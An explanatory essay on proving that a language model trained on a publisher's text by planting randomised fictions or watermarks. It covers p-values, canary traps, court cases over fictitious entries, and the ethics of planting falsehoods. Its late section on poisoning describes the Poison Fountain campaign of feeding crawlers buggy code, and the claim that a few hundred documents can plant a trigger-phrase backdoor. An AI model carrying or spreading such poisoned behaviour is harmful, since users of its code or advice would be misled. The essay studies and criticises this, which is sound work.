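*What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how someone can make a membership test give the wrong answer about one text by planting a different, specially written text in the training set. An author could use this to support a baseless copyright suit.

### Drawing the fiction at random

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to choose the text at random from a list of alternatives before publishing it, then see where the chosen one comes in the model's ranking. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, had proposed a similar test a few months earlier. An encyclopedia publisher could carry it out like this:

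1. The editors invent a lighthouse engineer and write down ten possible birthplaces, ten causes of death and ten hobbies. That gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 equally plausible versions of one short biography.
2. They draw one version at random. The engineer was born in Whitby, died of a bee sting and collected barometers.
3. They put the numbered list, the result of the draw and the exact scoring method in a file, seal it and have the date recorded. Then they print the entry.
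4. Some years later they measure a model's loss on all 1,000 versions and rank them from lowest to highest.

Suppose that the printed version comes third. If the draw had no influence on the model's training, the model's ranking has nothing to do with which version the editors drew. Three of the 1,000 versions must occupy the top three places, and the editors had a 3 in 1,000 chance of drawing one of them. In general, for a rank of *k* among *N* versions,

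*p* = *k* ÷ *N*

so here *p* = 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.003. This is the probability of doing at least this well by luck. It is not the probability that the developer is innocent, which also depends on how likely the developer was to have used the encyclopedia in the first place.

The calculation requires no knowledge of the training data or the model's design. As with Heritage Pie's attributes, the draw doesn't favour versions that are easier for a model to predict, so *p* is correct even if some versions are more plausible than others. Plausibility still matters because an odd version may put readers off, and editors who draw one will be tempted to draw again. If they do, the choice is no longer random and the formula no longer applies.

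The sealed file prevents the publisher from looking at the model's ranking first and then making up a list of alternatives on which the printed version does well. A convenient seal is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. The publisher adds a long random password to the file, publishes the hash in a newspaper, and reveals the file when the case comes to court. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check that it matches.

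A dated seal doesn't show that the draw was random, since the editors might have picked their favourite version and sealed that. They could avoid this suspicion by sealing the numbered list first and using a public lottery the following week to pick the number. Outsiders would know that version 417 was the real one without knowing its contents.

The test doesn't work for entries that already exist, because it requires the entry to have been drawn at random from a sealed list. Christine Lindberg did not choose *esquivalience* that way, so comparing it with control entries written now may be persuasive but can't give an exact *p*-value.

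### How many copies the test needs

A valid test can still fail to detect anything. Wei, Wang and Jia studied this by adding the same random string of characters to the end of each document in a collection, then comparing a model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, marking more documents made the string easier to detect, though the gains were small beyond about 200 documents. Longer strings also helped, because the loss on a long string depends less on chance.

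They then looked for accidental watermarks in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights whose training text is mostly public. They used hashes, which look like random strings and which programmers often paste into questions on the website Stack Exchange. BLOOM's loss reliably distinguished real hashes from random strings once a hash had occurred about 90 times. Some of the longest hashes, with 128 characters, were very easy to detect after only 12 occurrences. A couple of others were hard to detect even though they occurred many times, because most of the occurrences were in a single document.

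The figure of 90 is rough because it comes from hashes that happened to be in the data. A hash is also easier to recognise than a plausible fact about a lighthouse engineer. But BLOOM is a large model trained on 366 billion tokens, so this is better evidence about commercial models than the experiments with Heritage Pie or most of those with copyright traps.

### Two hundred publishers

A *p* of 0.003 sounds conclusive, but it depends on how many people ran the test. Suppose that 200 publishers each plant a fiction and test the same model, which trained on none of their works. The expected number with a result at least this strong is 200 × 0.003 = 0.6. The chance that at least one publisher gets such a result is

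1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

so there is nearly an even chance that somebody will have grounds for a false accusation. The other 199 publishers have no reason to announce that they found nothing, and the court sees only the one striking result. The same thing happens if one publisher tests 20 entries on ten models, or tries different scoring methods until one works.

The simplest correction is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 200 tests, *p* must be no more than 0.00025. A list of 1,000 versions can't meet that threshold, because even first place gives a *p* of 0.001. The publisher would need at least 4,000 versions, and the printed one would have to come first. It could get that many by adding a fourth detail to the biography.

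This correction is harsh if many of the publishers have a real case. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) instead limits the expected share of identifications that are false, an approach it adapts from Benjamini and Hochberg. Their original method sorts the results from strongest to weakest and gives the weaker ones a more lenient threshold. If 20 of the 200 publishers had results of 0.005 or lower, all 20 would pass at the 5% level, because 0.05 × 20 ÷ 200 = 0.005. One of those 20 accusations might well be wrong. That may be acceptable for deciding whom to investigate, but it is harder to defend in a judgment against a particular company.

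### Marking the style instead of the facts

More recent tests apply the random draw to the wording of a text. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026), a language model paraphrases the publisher's documents using a secret key. At each position, the key divides the vocabulary into two halves and makes the model more likely to choose words from one of them. Readers don't notice the change, but a model trained on the paraphrased text becomes slightly more likely to use the same words.

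The publisher can test a suspect model the same way as in the lighthouse engineer's test, using keys instead of biographies. The publisher runs the model over the marked documents, counts how often its predicted next token is in the favoured half, and repeats the count for other random keys. If the real key ranks fifth among a million, *p* is 0.000005.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a problem that earlier studies had missed. One of their keys scored higher than another even on models that had never trained on marked text, apparently because it suited the model and the documents. The *p*-values were still correct on average over many keys, but a publisher has only one key. If it is a high-scoring one, the publisher may get misleadingly strong results from one model after another. The researchers suggest testing keys on other models beforehand and discarding any that score too high. The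 editors of a fictitious entry could similarly test it on a model whose training data ended before they printed the entry. If the printed version already ranks well in that model, its rank in a later model is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

The method also works only if the model sees a lot of the marked text during training. When the marked text appeared once in a training run of 10 billion tokens, making up about 0.005% of it, the test found nothing. Ordinary loss-based tests worked almost perfectly on the same documents, but they used the model's losses along with either comparison texts known to be absent from the training data or a set of similar models trained with and without the documents. Researchers who train their own models have all this, but a publisher facing a commercial developer usually doesn't. The marked-text test has a guaranteed false positive rate, which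 the loss-based tests lack, but it misses more.

Failing to detect a plant is weak evidence that the developer did not train on the text. In *SIGIL*, Weinberg (2026) tested several kinds of planted phrases and code patterns in models of different sizes and detected between 33% and 78% of them, depending on the conditions.

### When a chatbot gives only text

With most commercial chatbots, the publisher can't rank the versions by loss, but it can ask who the engineer was and check which version the model gives. An exact match is excellent evidence, because the chance of getting the printed version out of 1,000 by luck is 0.001. If the model gives a different version, the publisher learns almost nothing, since the printed one may still have ranked third. The publisher therefore can't detect a weak memory this way.

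It can recover some of this by asking many times, or by having the model choose between two versions at a time, in random order, and counting each version's wins. The *p*-value remains valid as long as the procedure treats all 1,000 versions alike. Text answers were enough for Heritage Pie. When Cui and colleagues questioned their model, the pie's planted attributes scored almost 16 standard deviations above the average for random combinations, though the model had been trained on the pie unusually recently.

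Watermarks in the wording are harder to detect from a model's answers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues needed the model's predictions at each position in the marked documents, because models trained on little watermarked text generated text with too little of the watermark to detect.

In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) developed a watermark that can be detected from a model's output alone. They picked 250 random pairs of common words and had GPT-5 make small edits to a dataset of exam questions so that the two words in each pair appeared together more often. After finetuning a model on the edited questions, they asked it to write 20,000 questions and checked which pairs had become unusually frequent.

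Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of all possible word pairs are unusually frequent in the model's questions. If the model never trained on the edited dataset, about 5 of the 250 secret pairs should be among them. The probability of finding 15 or more by chance is about 0.0002. This guarantee again depends entirely on the pairs having been chosen at random.

In 60 trials with four models, the method detected the watermark 58 times at the 5% level. The best competing method that used only answers detected it 36 times. Huang and colleagues also tested 1,000 random sets of pairs on models that had not trained on edited text, and false positives were generally no more frequent than the chosen threshold allowed. The signal weakened as they diluted the edited questions with other text. When the edited questions made up 0.7% of the finetuning text, the signal was still significant in the two larger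 models, with 8 and 9 billion weights, but not in the two smaller ones. All these tests used finetuning, and it is still an open question whether the method works for pretraining, where a dictionary would be a far smaller share of the text.

### Whose copy was it?

The random draw shows that the publisher's choice influenced the model's training, but it doesn't show that the developer ever had the publisher's work. A model could also rank the printed version first if it learned the entry from a blogger's quotation.

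This is the same as the Harry Potter problem, and it is why Zhang and colleagues recommend planting meaningless strings where only a web crawler will read them, such as in the code of a web page, so that nobody has any reason to quote them. A fictitious entry can't have this protection because it is there for readers to see. The same difficulty has already come up in lawsuits over real books. Some authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books as evidence, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it could have learned to do that from Wikipedia.

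The text may also have come from another chatbot. Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one. *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives Vicuna, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 as examples of models whose makers used GPT-4 in this way. If the stronger model had learned about the lighthouse engineer, its answers could pass on the bee sting and the barometers to a model whose developer had never collected any reference books. The stronger model's developer might even have had a licence for the encyclopedia.

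A publisher can make these explanations less likely by searching the web for the engineer's name, ideally at regular intervals from the day of publication, although a search won't find private collections or pirated files. It can also plant many obscure fictions throughout the work. A blogger might quote one, but nobody is likely to quote 60 without knowing they are fictitious. If a model knows 40 of the 60, its developer probably trained it on all or most of the encyclopedia, but the copy could have come from the publisher's website, a library scan or a pirate.

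No statistical method protects the developer against a dishonest publisher. A publisher could post its own fiction on hundreds of web pages under other names, wait for a developer to collect them, and then run a valid test. A court would have to look for those pages.

### A different version for each licensee

The publisher can find out which copy a model trained on by setting a canary trap, which gives each recipient a different version. Suppose the publisher has 40 licensees and its own website. It draws 41 of the 1,000 biographies at random and assigns one to each licensee and one to the website. In licensee 17's copy, the engineer was born in Cromer and died in a balloon. If a model's output includes both details, the text came from that copy, either directly or through somebody who repeated it.

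The publisher must account for having 41 suspects, because even if the model trained on none of the copies, the chance that some recipient's version comes first is 41 ÷ 1,000, or about 4%. With a second, independent fiction, the chance that the same recipient's versions come first in both rankings falls to about 41 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.00004.

Mixed copies are more of a problem. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the example of a film distributor who sends reviewers copies with different marks hidden in the scenes. If several reviewers combine scenes from their copies, the leaked film matches no single copy. Sets of marks called fingerprinting codes still identify at least one culprit, as long as no more than a certain number work together. A developer can mix copies without anyone conspiring, by collecting text from two licensees. The model might then reproduce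 the birthplace from one copy and the cause of death from the other.

Dividing a plant among licensees also makes each version rarer, and rare text is hard for a model to learn. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured this by dividing a fixed amount of marked text among more keys. With two keys, after two passes through the text, their test perfectly separated models that had trained on a given key's text from models that had not (an AUC of 1), though they tested only a handful of models. With 16 keys, the AUC was 0.65 after two passes, 0.84 after four, and close to 1 only after eight.

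Identifying the copy does not identify the person responsible. Licensee 17 may have sold the text to the developer, posted it on a public website where a crawler found it, or been hacked. At this point, the contract between the publisher and the licensee will often matter more than the statistics.

### Planted facts in court

In decades of court cases, fictitious entries in reference works have generally worked better as evidence of copying than as grounds for a lawsuit. Rural Telephone Service, a small company in Kansas, refused to license its telephone listings to Feist Publications, which was compiling a directory for 11 service areas. Feist took the listings it needed anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, and four of those were fictitious entries Rural had planted to catch copiers.

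Two lower courts ruled for Rural, but the Supreme Court reversed their decision on 27 March 1991 (Stanford, *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co*, 1991). Names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, which nobody can own, and arranging them alphabetically takes no originality. Rural therefore lost, even though the four fictitious listings had established where Feist got its data.

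Fred Worth, who wrote trivia encyclopedias, lost in much the same way. He had invented the first name Philip for the television detective Columbo, and it appeared as an answer in the board game Trivial Pursuit. According to Trivia Hall of Fame's *Secret Stuff*, he sued in October 1984 for $300 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Infringement Is Not a Trivial Pursuit* (1987) reported that the game's creators did not deny consulting his books, so the planted name proved something nobody disputed. The federal appeals court, in an opinion by Circuit Judge Nelson, upheld the ruling against him.

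About five of Worth's accidental mistakes also appeared in the game, according to Trivia Hall of Fame. An accidental mistake shows copying as well as a planted one does, provided nobody else has made it. Worth argued that if true facts belong to everybody, his false ones must be fiction, which the law protects.

A federal court in New York rejected the same idea in 1992, in *Nester's Map & Guide Corp. v. Hagstrom Map Co.*, a dispute over invented streets. The court reasoned that if the law treated false facts as fiction even when a map presented them as true, nobody could safely copy true facts, because any of them might be a trap. A publisher that presents a street as real can't later claim it as fiction against a competitor. In *fake facts and copyright traps*, a post on a Canadian law-school blog, Dylan (2025) links Worth's case to Encyclopedia Britannica's lawsuit against Perplexity and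 expects courts to keep holding that facts, true or fake, have no copyright.

Traps can still be useful against AI developers despite these decisions. Copyright doesn't protect the invented fact, but it can protect the wording of an encyclopedia's articles. A publisher could use the fake entry on the lighthouse engineer to show that the developer copied the encyclopedia, and base its claim on the thousands of genuine articles copied with it. Rural had no such articles on which to base a claim, only names and numbers.

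The most lucrative case of this kind ended in 2001, when Britain's Automobile Association agreed to pay £20 million to settle a claim that it had copied maps by Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency. Ordnance Survey denied planting mistakes and said it had recognised its maps by features of their style, such as the width of the roads. How wide to draw a road is a mapmaker's choice, not a fact about the world, so this evidence avoided the difficulty that defeated Rural and Worth. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on the evidence.

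Proof that a developer copied protected articles doesn't settle whether the copying was unlawful. Wei, Wang and Jia note that training on copyrighted text is not automatically infringement. In the United States, the developer can argue that the use was fair. In the European Union, companies may mine text that they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, so a publisher there would have to show that it had done so. The developer may also have bought a licence, perhaps from a company that had the right to resell the text.

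*The New York Times*, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, relies partly on ChatGPT's ability to reproduce long passages from its articles. Zhang and colleagues consider this evidence sound if the passage is long and unpredictable and the tester has not tried too many prompts. They roughly estimate the chance of an exact match by luck by dividing the number of prompts by the number of plausible continuations. If a lawyer tries ten prompts and each has ten million plausible continuations, the chance is about one in a million. This method doesn't require a sealed list, but it only works for text that the model has memorized almost perfectly.

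Reddit's lawsuit against Perplexity does rely on planted text, but as evidence of live fetching and not of training.

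## When planting a fiction is honest

Anyone who plants a fiction in a reference work means to deceive whoever copies the work, but an invented dictionary entry can also mislead a reader who looks it up, a person who asks a model that has learned it, and a scholar who cites the dictionary decades later.

Copiers have the weakest complaint about being deceived by a planted entry. A company that reprints a rival's dictionary passes off the rival's research as its own, and the false word embarrasses it only because it did no research. But some copiers are within their rights. Rural's four false entries deceived Feist, which the Supreme Court decided was free to take Rural's telephone listings. A developer that has paid to license a dictionary also has good reason to expect real words.

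### The publisher's case and the reader's

A publisher can argue that the harm is tiny and the evidence is hard to get any other way. An invented word takes up a line or two, and nobody needs to know what it means. If a dictionary has five fake entries among 100,000, a reader who looks up 1,000 different words has about a 5% chance of seeing any of them.

Readers can object to fake entries however rare they are, because people look up words they don't know and so can't check the definitions. Wendy Grossman, who has worked on a dictionary, wrote in netwars that she finds *esquivalience* a useful word but fake entries in dictionaries "peculiarly distasteful". She minds a fake town less, because anyone can go and see whether it exists. A new word is harder to check, since every genuine word was also new once. She would have preferred Oxford to plant two fake words that defined each other. A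 copier would have taken both, and a reader who followed the cross-reference would have got the joke.

Grossman is a little generous to mapmakers here, because a driver who checks a false town by going there has already wasted time on the trip. Drivers also seldom know to check. The Goethe-Institut describes trap streets as errors that mapmakers add "without our knowledge".

Later scholars are worse off than either. *Zzxjoanw* stayed in successive editions of Rupert Hughes's book into the 1950s, and the publisher of the jungftak entry could not find where the bird had come from. An editor who tells nobody about a trap may leave behind an error that even the publisher can't identify.

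A publisher could meet the readers' complaint by hiding the fiction from them, or by telling them that it is there.

### Text that only a machine reads

Cui and colleagues, who invented Heritage Pie, acknowledge that their method adds false information to training data. They defend it by arguing that a website's owner can make the planted text "entirely invisible to regular users browsing the website". Only unauthorised scrapers would then pick it up, and they should not have been taking the text. Cui and colleagues suggest camouflaging the text or putting it in a small footer, although people can read a footer.

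This defence can mislead people who use screen readers, programs that read a page aloud. TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) describes ShieldFont, a free web font that displays the author's real sentence while the page's code contains a different one. About a quarter of the words in the code are decoys of the same grammatical type as the words they replace. Screen readers work from the code, so they read the decoys to blind visitors. ShieldFont's makers have added a feature that supplies the real text, but it is still in beta. A website's owner can also mark a planted passage so that screen readers skip it, but a scraper can use the same marking to drop the passage.

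Search engines also read the code, and Cui and colleagues put their fiction on the same pages as genuine writing that the owner presumably wants people to find, so a search engine may index both. A chatbot that searches the web could then fetch the page and repeat the fiction to somebody who never visited the site.

Not every automated visitor is an unauthorised scraper. Tori Noble, in an article collected under Techdirt's *scraping*, points out that journalists, researchers and watchdog groups use crawlers to find security flaws and investigate discrimination, and that the Internet Archive uses them to preserve old versions of websites. A researcher who extracts the plain text of an archived page in 2040 will also get the invisible sentence, and may have nobody left to ask about it.

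Licensed users may receive the fiction because the publisher exports their copy from the same database as the website. The publisher can send them a clean copy, unless it wants to use the fiction to find out which licensee leaked the text. Grossman mentions an older version of this arrangement, in which companies that rent out mailing lists add a few false names. If mail reaches one of those names after the rental ends, the company knows the customer broke the contract. The false names cost the customer a few stamps, and a contract can mention them without listing them, so the customer agrees to the deception in advance.

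The defence is weakest when applied to people who later ask the model questions. The researchers showed that their watermark worked by asking their own model about the pie and mostly getting the planted details back. A member of the public who asked the same questions would have received the same false answers. The developer took the text, but its customers are misinformed, and most of them don't know where the training text came from.

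Few people will ask about a pie they have never heard of, and being wrong about its vegetables does them no harm. This is a good defence of Heritage Pie, but it works because the pie is trivial, not because the text is invisible.

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, traps crawlers without using false statements. Its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that when its software suspects a crawler of ignoring instructions to stay away, it leads the crawler into a maze of AI-written pages. To avoid spreading misinformation, Cloudflare fills the pages with scientific facts unrelated to the site. It hides the links from human visitors and tells search engines not to index the pages. The product's documentation, *AI Labyrinth*, shows that the company still offered the maze in August 2026.

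The maze identifies a crawler while it is still on the site, because hardly any human would follow four such links in a row. But it can't show later that a model trained on the pages, since the facts in them are true and the model could have learned them elsewhere. A publisher that wants to test a finished model needs something that exists only in its own text. A random string of characters would work without making a false claim, but it is easier to filter out than a fiction.

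### Telling the reader

In the preface to *Chambers's Shorter Six-Figure Mathematical Tables*, Leslie Comrie, a leading maker of mathematical tables, warned readers that the tables contained small errors. According to the IT History Society's *It's a trap!*, he wrote that no error should exceed 0.52 units of the last decimal, and that the errors above 0.51 could be counted "on the fingers of one hand". The known ones, he added, "form an uncomfortable trap for any would-be plagiarist". The society dates the volume to 1949, but a review, *Chambers's Shorter Six-Figure Mathematical Tables* (1951), gives 1950. A 1964 printing still carried the warning.

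These errors were very small. Even a correctly rounded value can be off by up to half a unit in its last digit. Suppose the true value is 0.34567148. The correct entry to six decimals is 0.345671, which is off by 0.48 of a unit, while 0.345672 is off by 0.52. Printing the wrong entry adds only 0.04 of a unit of error, or four hundred-millionths, but a plagiarist who copies the table will have the same wrong last digit. A rival who calculated the tables independently might get one such value wrong, because it lies so close to the halfway point, but is very unlikely to get the same several wrong.

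Comrie wrote of errors "known to exist", which suggests that he found them and left them in. If so, they were not fictitious entries, since nobody invented them. The ethical question is much the same, because in either case an editor knowingly prints a wrong entry. In its article, the IT History Society notes the tension in using errors to protect a book sold on its accuracy. It also doubts that an unknown plagiarist could have competed with the names of Chambers and Comrie, in which case the trap protected very little.

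Still, Comrie told his readers nearly everything they needed. His preface gave the maximum size of the errors and roughly how many of the worst ones to expect, but not where they were. An engineer could decide from this that the tables were accurate enough for designing a bridge.

A driver's atlas of Athens has a warning about trap streets inside its front cover. Like Comrie's, the warning is addressed to potential copiers, but honest drivers can read it too. It would help them more if the publisher also gave the number of traps and promised that none was on a main road.

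The German medical dictionary *Pschyrembel* went further by making its fictitious entry an open joke. The comedian Loriot introduced the stone louse in a 1976 parody of a nature documentary, in which the animal ate 28 kilograms of stone a day. The dictionary first included it in 1983, under the Latin name *Petrophaga lorioti*, and recommended it for bladder, gall and kidney stones. *Pschyrembel Klinisches Wörterbuch*, a 2017 review from Psychosoziale Gesundheit, lists Loriot's famous louse among the attractions of the dictionary, which has about 25,000 entries. Readers who know Loriot aren't deceived, though a foreign student might be.

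The louse is now too famous to show what a model was trained on. It might still embarrass a publisher who copied the dictionary without reading it. A secret entry is a better test, but readers get no warning that it is fictitious.

A notice that gives the number of fakes but not their location keeps most of the advantages of both disclosure and secrecy. Some publications have done this for fun. *Muse*, an American children's magazine, prints a spread of science news in which one story is false and invites readers to guess which. The zoologist Tim Flannery's book *Astonishing Animals* includes one imaginary animal for readers to find.

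A publisher's notice that its dictionary contains fake entries does little to help a copier remove them. Suppose the publisher announces five fakes among 100,000 entries, and a copier throws out a random tenth of the dictionary to be safe. The chance that this removes all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. To do better, the copier has to check the entries, which is the work it was trying to avoid. A developer could use software to delete every word that no other dictionary contains, but that would also remove genuine rare words, and it could be done without the notice.

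On the web, a notice that a reference work contains fictitious entries has to be on every entry's page, because readers who arrive from a search engine never see the preface. Readers of a printed dictionary can also overlook a notice in the preface. Most importantly, a notice protects only people who read the publisher's copy. Models trained on documents labelled as false often learned the false content anyway, so a line in a preface is unlikely to reach someone who asks a chatbot.

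### Probing and poisoning

Some people plant falsehoods to damage models rather than to test them. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that started in January 2026. Website owners add hidden links to their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to code with logic errors and other bugs. The people behind it hope that models trained on the code will perform worse.

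Its supporters give their reasons openly. They agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. They don't think regulation alone can deal with the threat, because the technology has already spread around the world. "What's left is weapons," one of them told *The Register*. According to that source, the members work for major American AI companies.

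| | A publisher's probe | Poison Fountain |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn whether a model trained on the text | To damage AI systems |
| Quantity | A few fictions | A "practically endless stream" |
| Subject | Something nobody is likely to act on | Code that people may run |
| Disclosure | A notice to readers and a later correction | A public campaign, with hidden links on each site |

Purpose separates the two best. A probe can succeed without making any model noticeably worse, while Poison Fountain fails unless models get worse.

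The number of documents is a less reliable guide than what they contain. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026), an article by three scholars at Monash University, states that 250 poisoned documents could compromise the outputs of a model of any size. Cui and colleagues needed about the same number, 256, to make the pie reliably detectable. A few hundred pages can teach a model about a pie, but they could also teach it to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase.

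Disclosure doesn't neatly separate them either, since Poison Fountain has announced what it is doing and most publishers of fictitious entries never have. Its supporters are honest about their aims, but that doesn't make the act harmless.

The Monash scholars offer the best defence of poisoning. They compare it to older forms of sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls, and to civil disobedience, which the philosopher John Rawls thought helped stabilise a constitutional system even though it is illegal. They argue that poisoning may be justified if AI companies violate people's rights with the state's approval. But they concede that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist.

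That concession is a serious problem for Poison Fountain. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* gives two examples, a medical assistant that is wrong about one condition and banking software with a hidden security flaw. The patients and account holders would be harmed first, and nobody has asked for their consent. The project's reasoning also counts against it. If capable models have already spread too widely to stop, bad training data won't affect them, because their training is over. It can only affect later models, whose developers may filter it out. It is also not obvious that a model that writes faulty code is less dangerous to humanity than one that writes good code.

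### Five conditions

A good purpose is not enough to make a probe honest, because a publisher could cause the same harm as a poisoner by choosing the wrong subject. The publisher owes something to each group it might mislead, which suggests five conditions:

1. The subject is harmless, so that a person who believes the fiction will not make a worse decision about health, safety, money, the law or somebody's reputation.
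2. The number of fictions is small.
3. A notice gives the number and kind of fictions without identifying them.
4. A sealed, dated record lists every fiction.
5. The publisher sets a date in advance for revealing them.

The first condition matters most because it is the only one that fully protects people who ask a model. Cui and colleagues' list of things to invent includes food, clothing and buildings, but also medical instruments, weapons, intoxicants and people. They checked 200 of their generated texts for sensitive, private or offensive content and found nothing harmful. This check is useful, but it would not catch an inoffensive paragraph about a nonexistent surgical clamp.

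The second condition conflicts with what a publisher needs for a successful test, because models rarely learn a fiction from one copy. The publisher should count false claims and copies separately. Readers of a dictionary care how many entries are false. If the publisher spreads 256 pages about one false entry over the web, it adds only one false claim, but people and search engines will come across it far more often. A publisher that refuses to spread copies may have to accept that its probe will usually find nothing.

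A sealed record of the invented entries is useful as evidence, and it also protects readers and scholars because it stops a publisher from excusing a mistake by calling it a trap. If a library or a lawyer keeps a copy, the record can outlast the editor who invented the entries.

To correct a fictitious entry, a publisher has to name it as false where readers and search engines will find the correction. Removing the entry is not enough. The first printing of *The New Grove Dictionary of Music and Musicians* in 1980 included two composers who never existed, Guglielmo Baldini and Dag Henrik Esrum-Hellerup. The editors removed them from later printings, but libraries that had bought the first still had the false entries. A correction won't change models that have already learned a fiction, and it makes the test unreliable for later models, which may learn the fiction from the correction. A publisher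 that plants an entry in 2027 and plans to reveal it in 2032 therefore has five years to run its tests, but it should reveal the entry sooner if anyone starts to rely on it.

### A village, a drug interaction and a living person

An invented village can meet all five conditions if the mapmaker puts it in the right place. A hamlet on a dead-end lane wastes a few minutes of a curious driver's time. The same one on a mountain road, with a symbol for a petrol station, could leave someone stranded. The mapmaker should therefore add a name and nothing that a traveller might need. Changing the height of a mountain, another known kind of map trap, is much harder to defend because a pilot might rely on the figure. A model that has learned of the hamlet might add a pointless stop to a delivery route, but the driver will find out on arrival. If a business has taken the village's name by the time the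 publisher issues the correction, as happened at Agloe, the publisher has to explain that too.

An invented interaction between two real drugs fails the first condition, and meeting the other four doesn't make up for that. A patient who believes it may stop taking a medicine she needs. Doctors who read the notice would know that some warnings in the book are false but not which ones, so they might ignore a genuine one. The sealed record and the correction would come too late for anyone already harmed.

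Making up the drugs as well would reduce the danger but not remove it, because a reader or a language model could confuse an invented name with a similar real one. A chatbot suggested bixonimania, a wholly invented condition, to someone who had only described symptoms. A medical publisher can mark its text with random strings or distinctive wording instead. If it still wants a fictitious entry, the stone louse is a fairly safe example to follow, because nobody can obtain one.

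An invented living person can harm a real one, because a plausible name probably belongs to somebody. If a directory says that a fictitious accountant in Leeds was struck off for fraud, and a model learns this, a real accountant with the same name may lose clients. The editors can search for the name first and leave out anything discreditable, but readers might still try to hire or interview the invented person, or cite her as an expert.

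When a fiction names real people, their consent can solve part of the problem. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who published a false ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The journalist took first place, and the others on the list were either fictitious or real colleagues who had given permission. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Their users had not consented, but a false belief about hot dogs was unlikely to hurt them.

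It is safer for a reference work to invent someone who died long ago, left no descendants and held no views that anyone would cite. The editors of the *New Columbia Encyclopedia* came close with Lillian Mountweazel, a fictitious photographer whose death they dated two years before publication. Nobody could have hired her, but a student could still have cited her in an essay on American photography.
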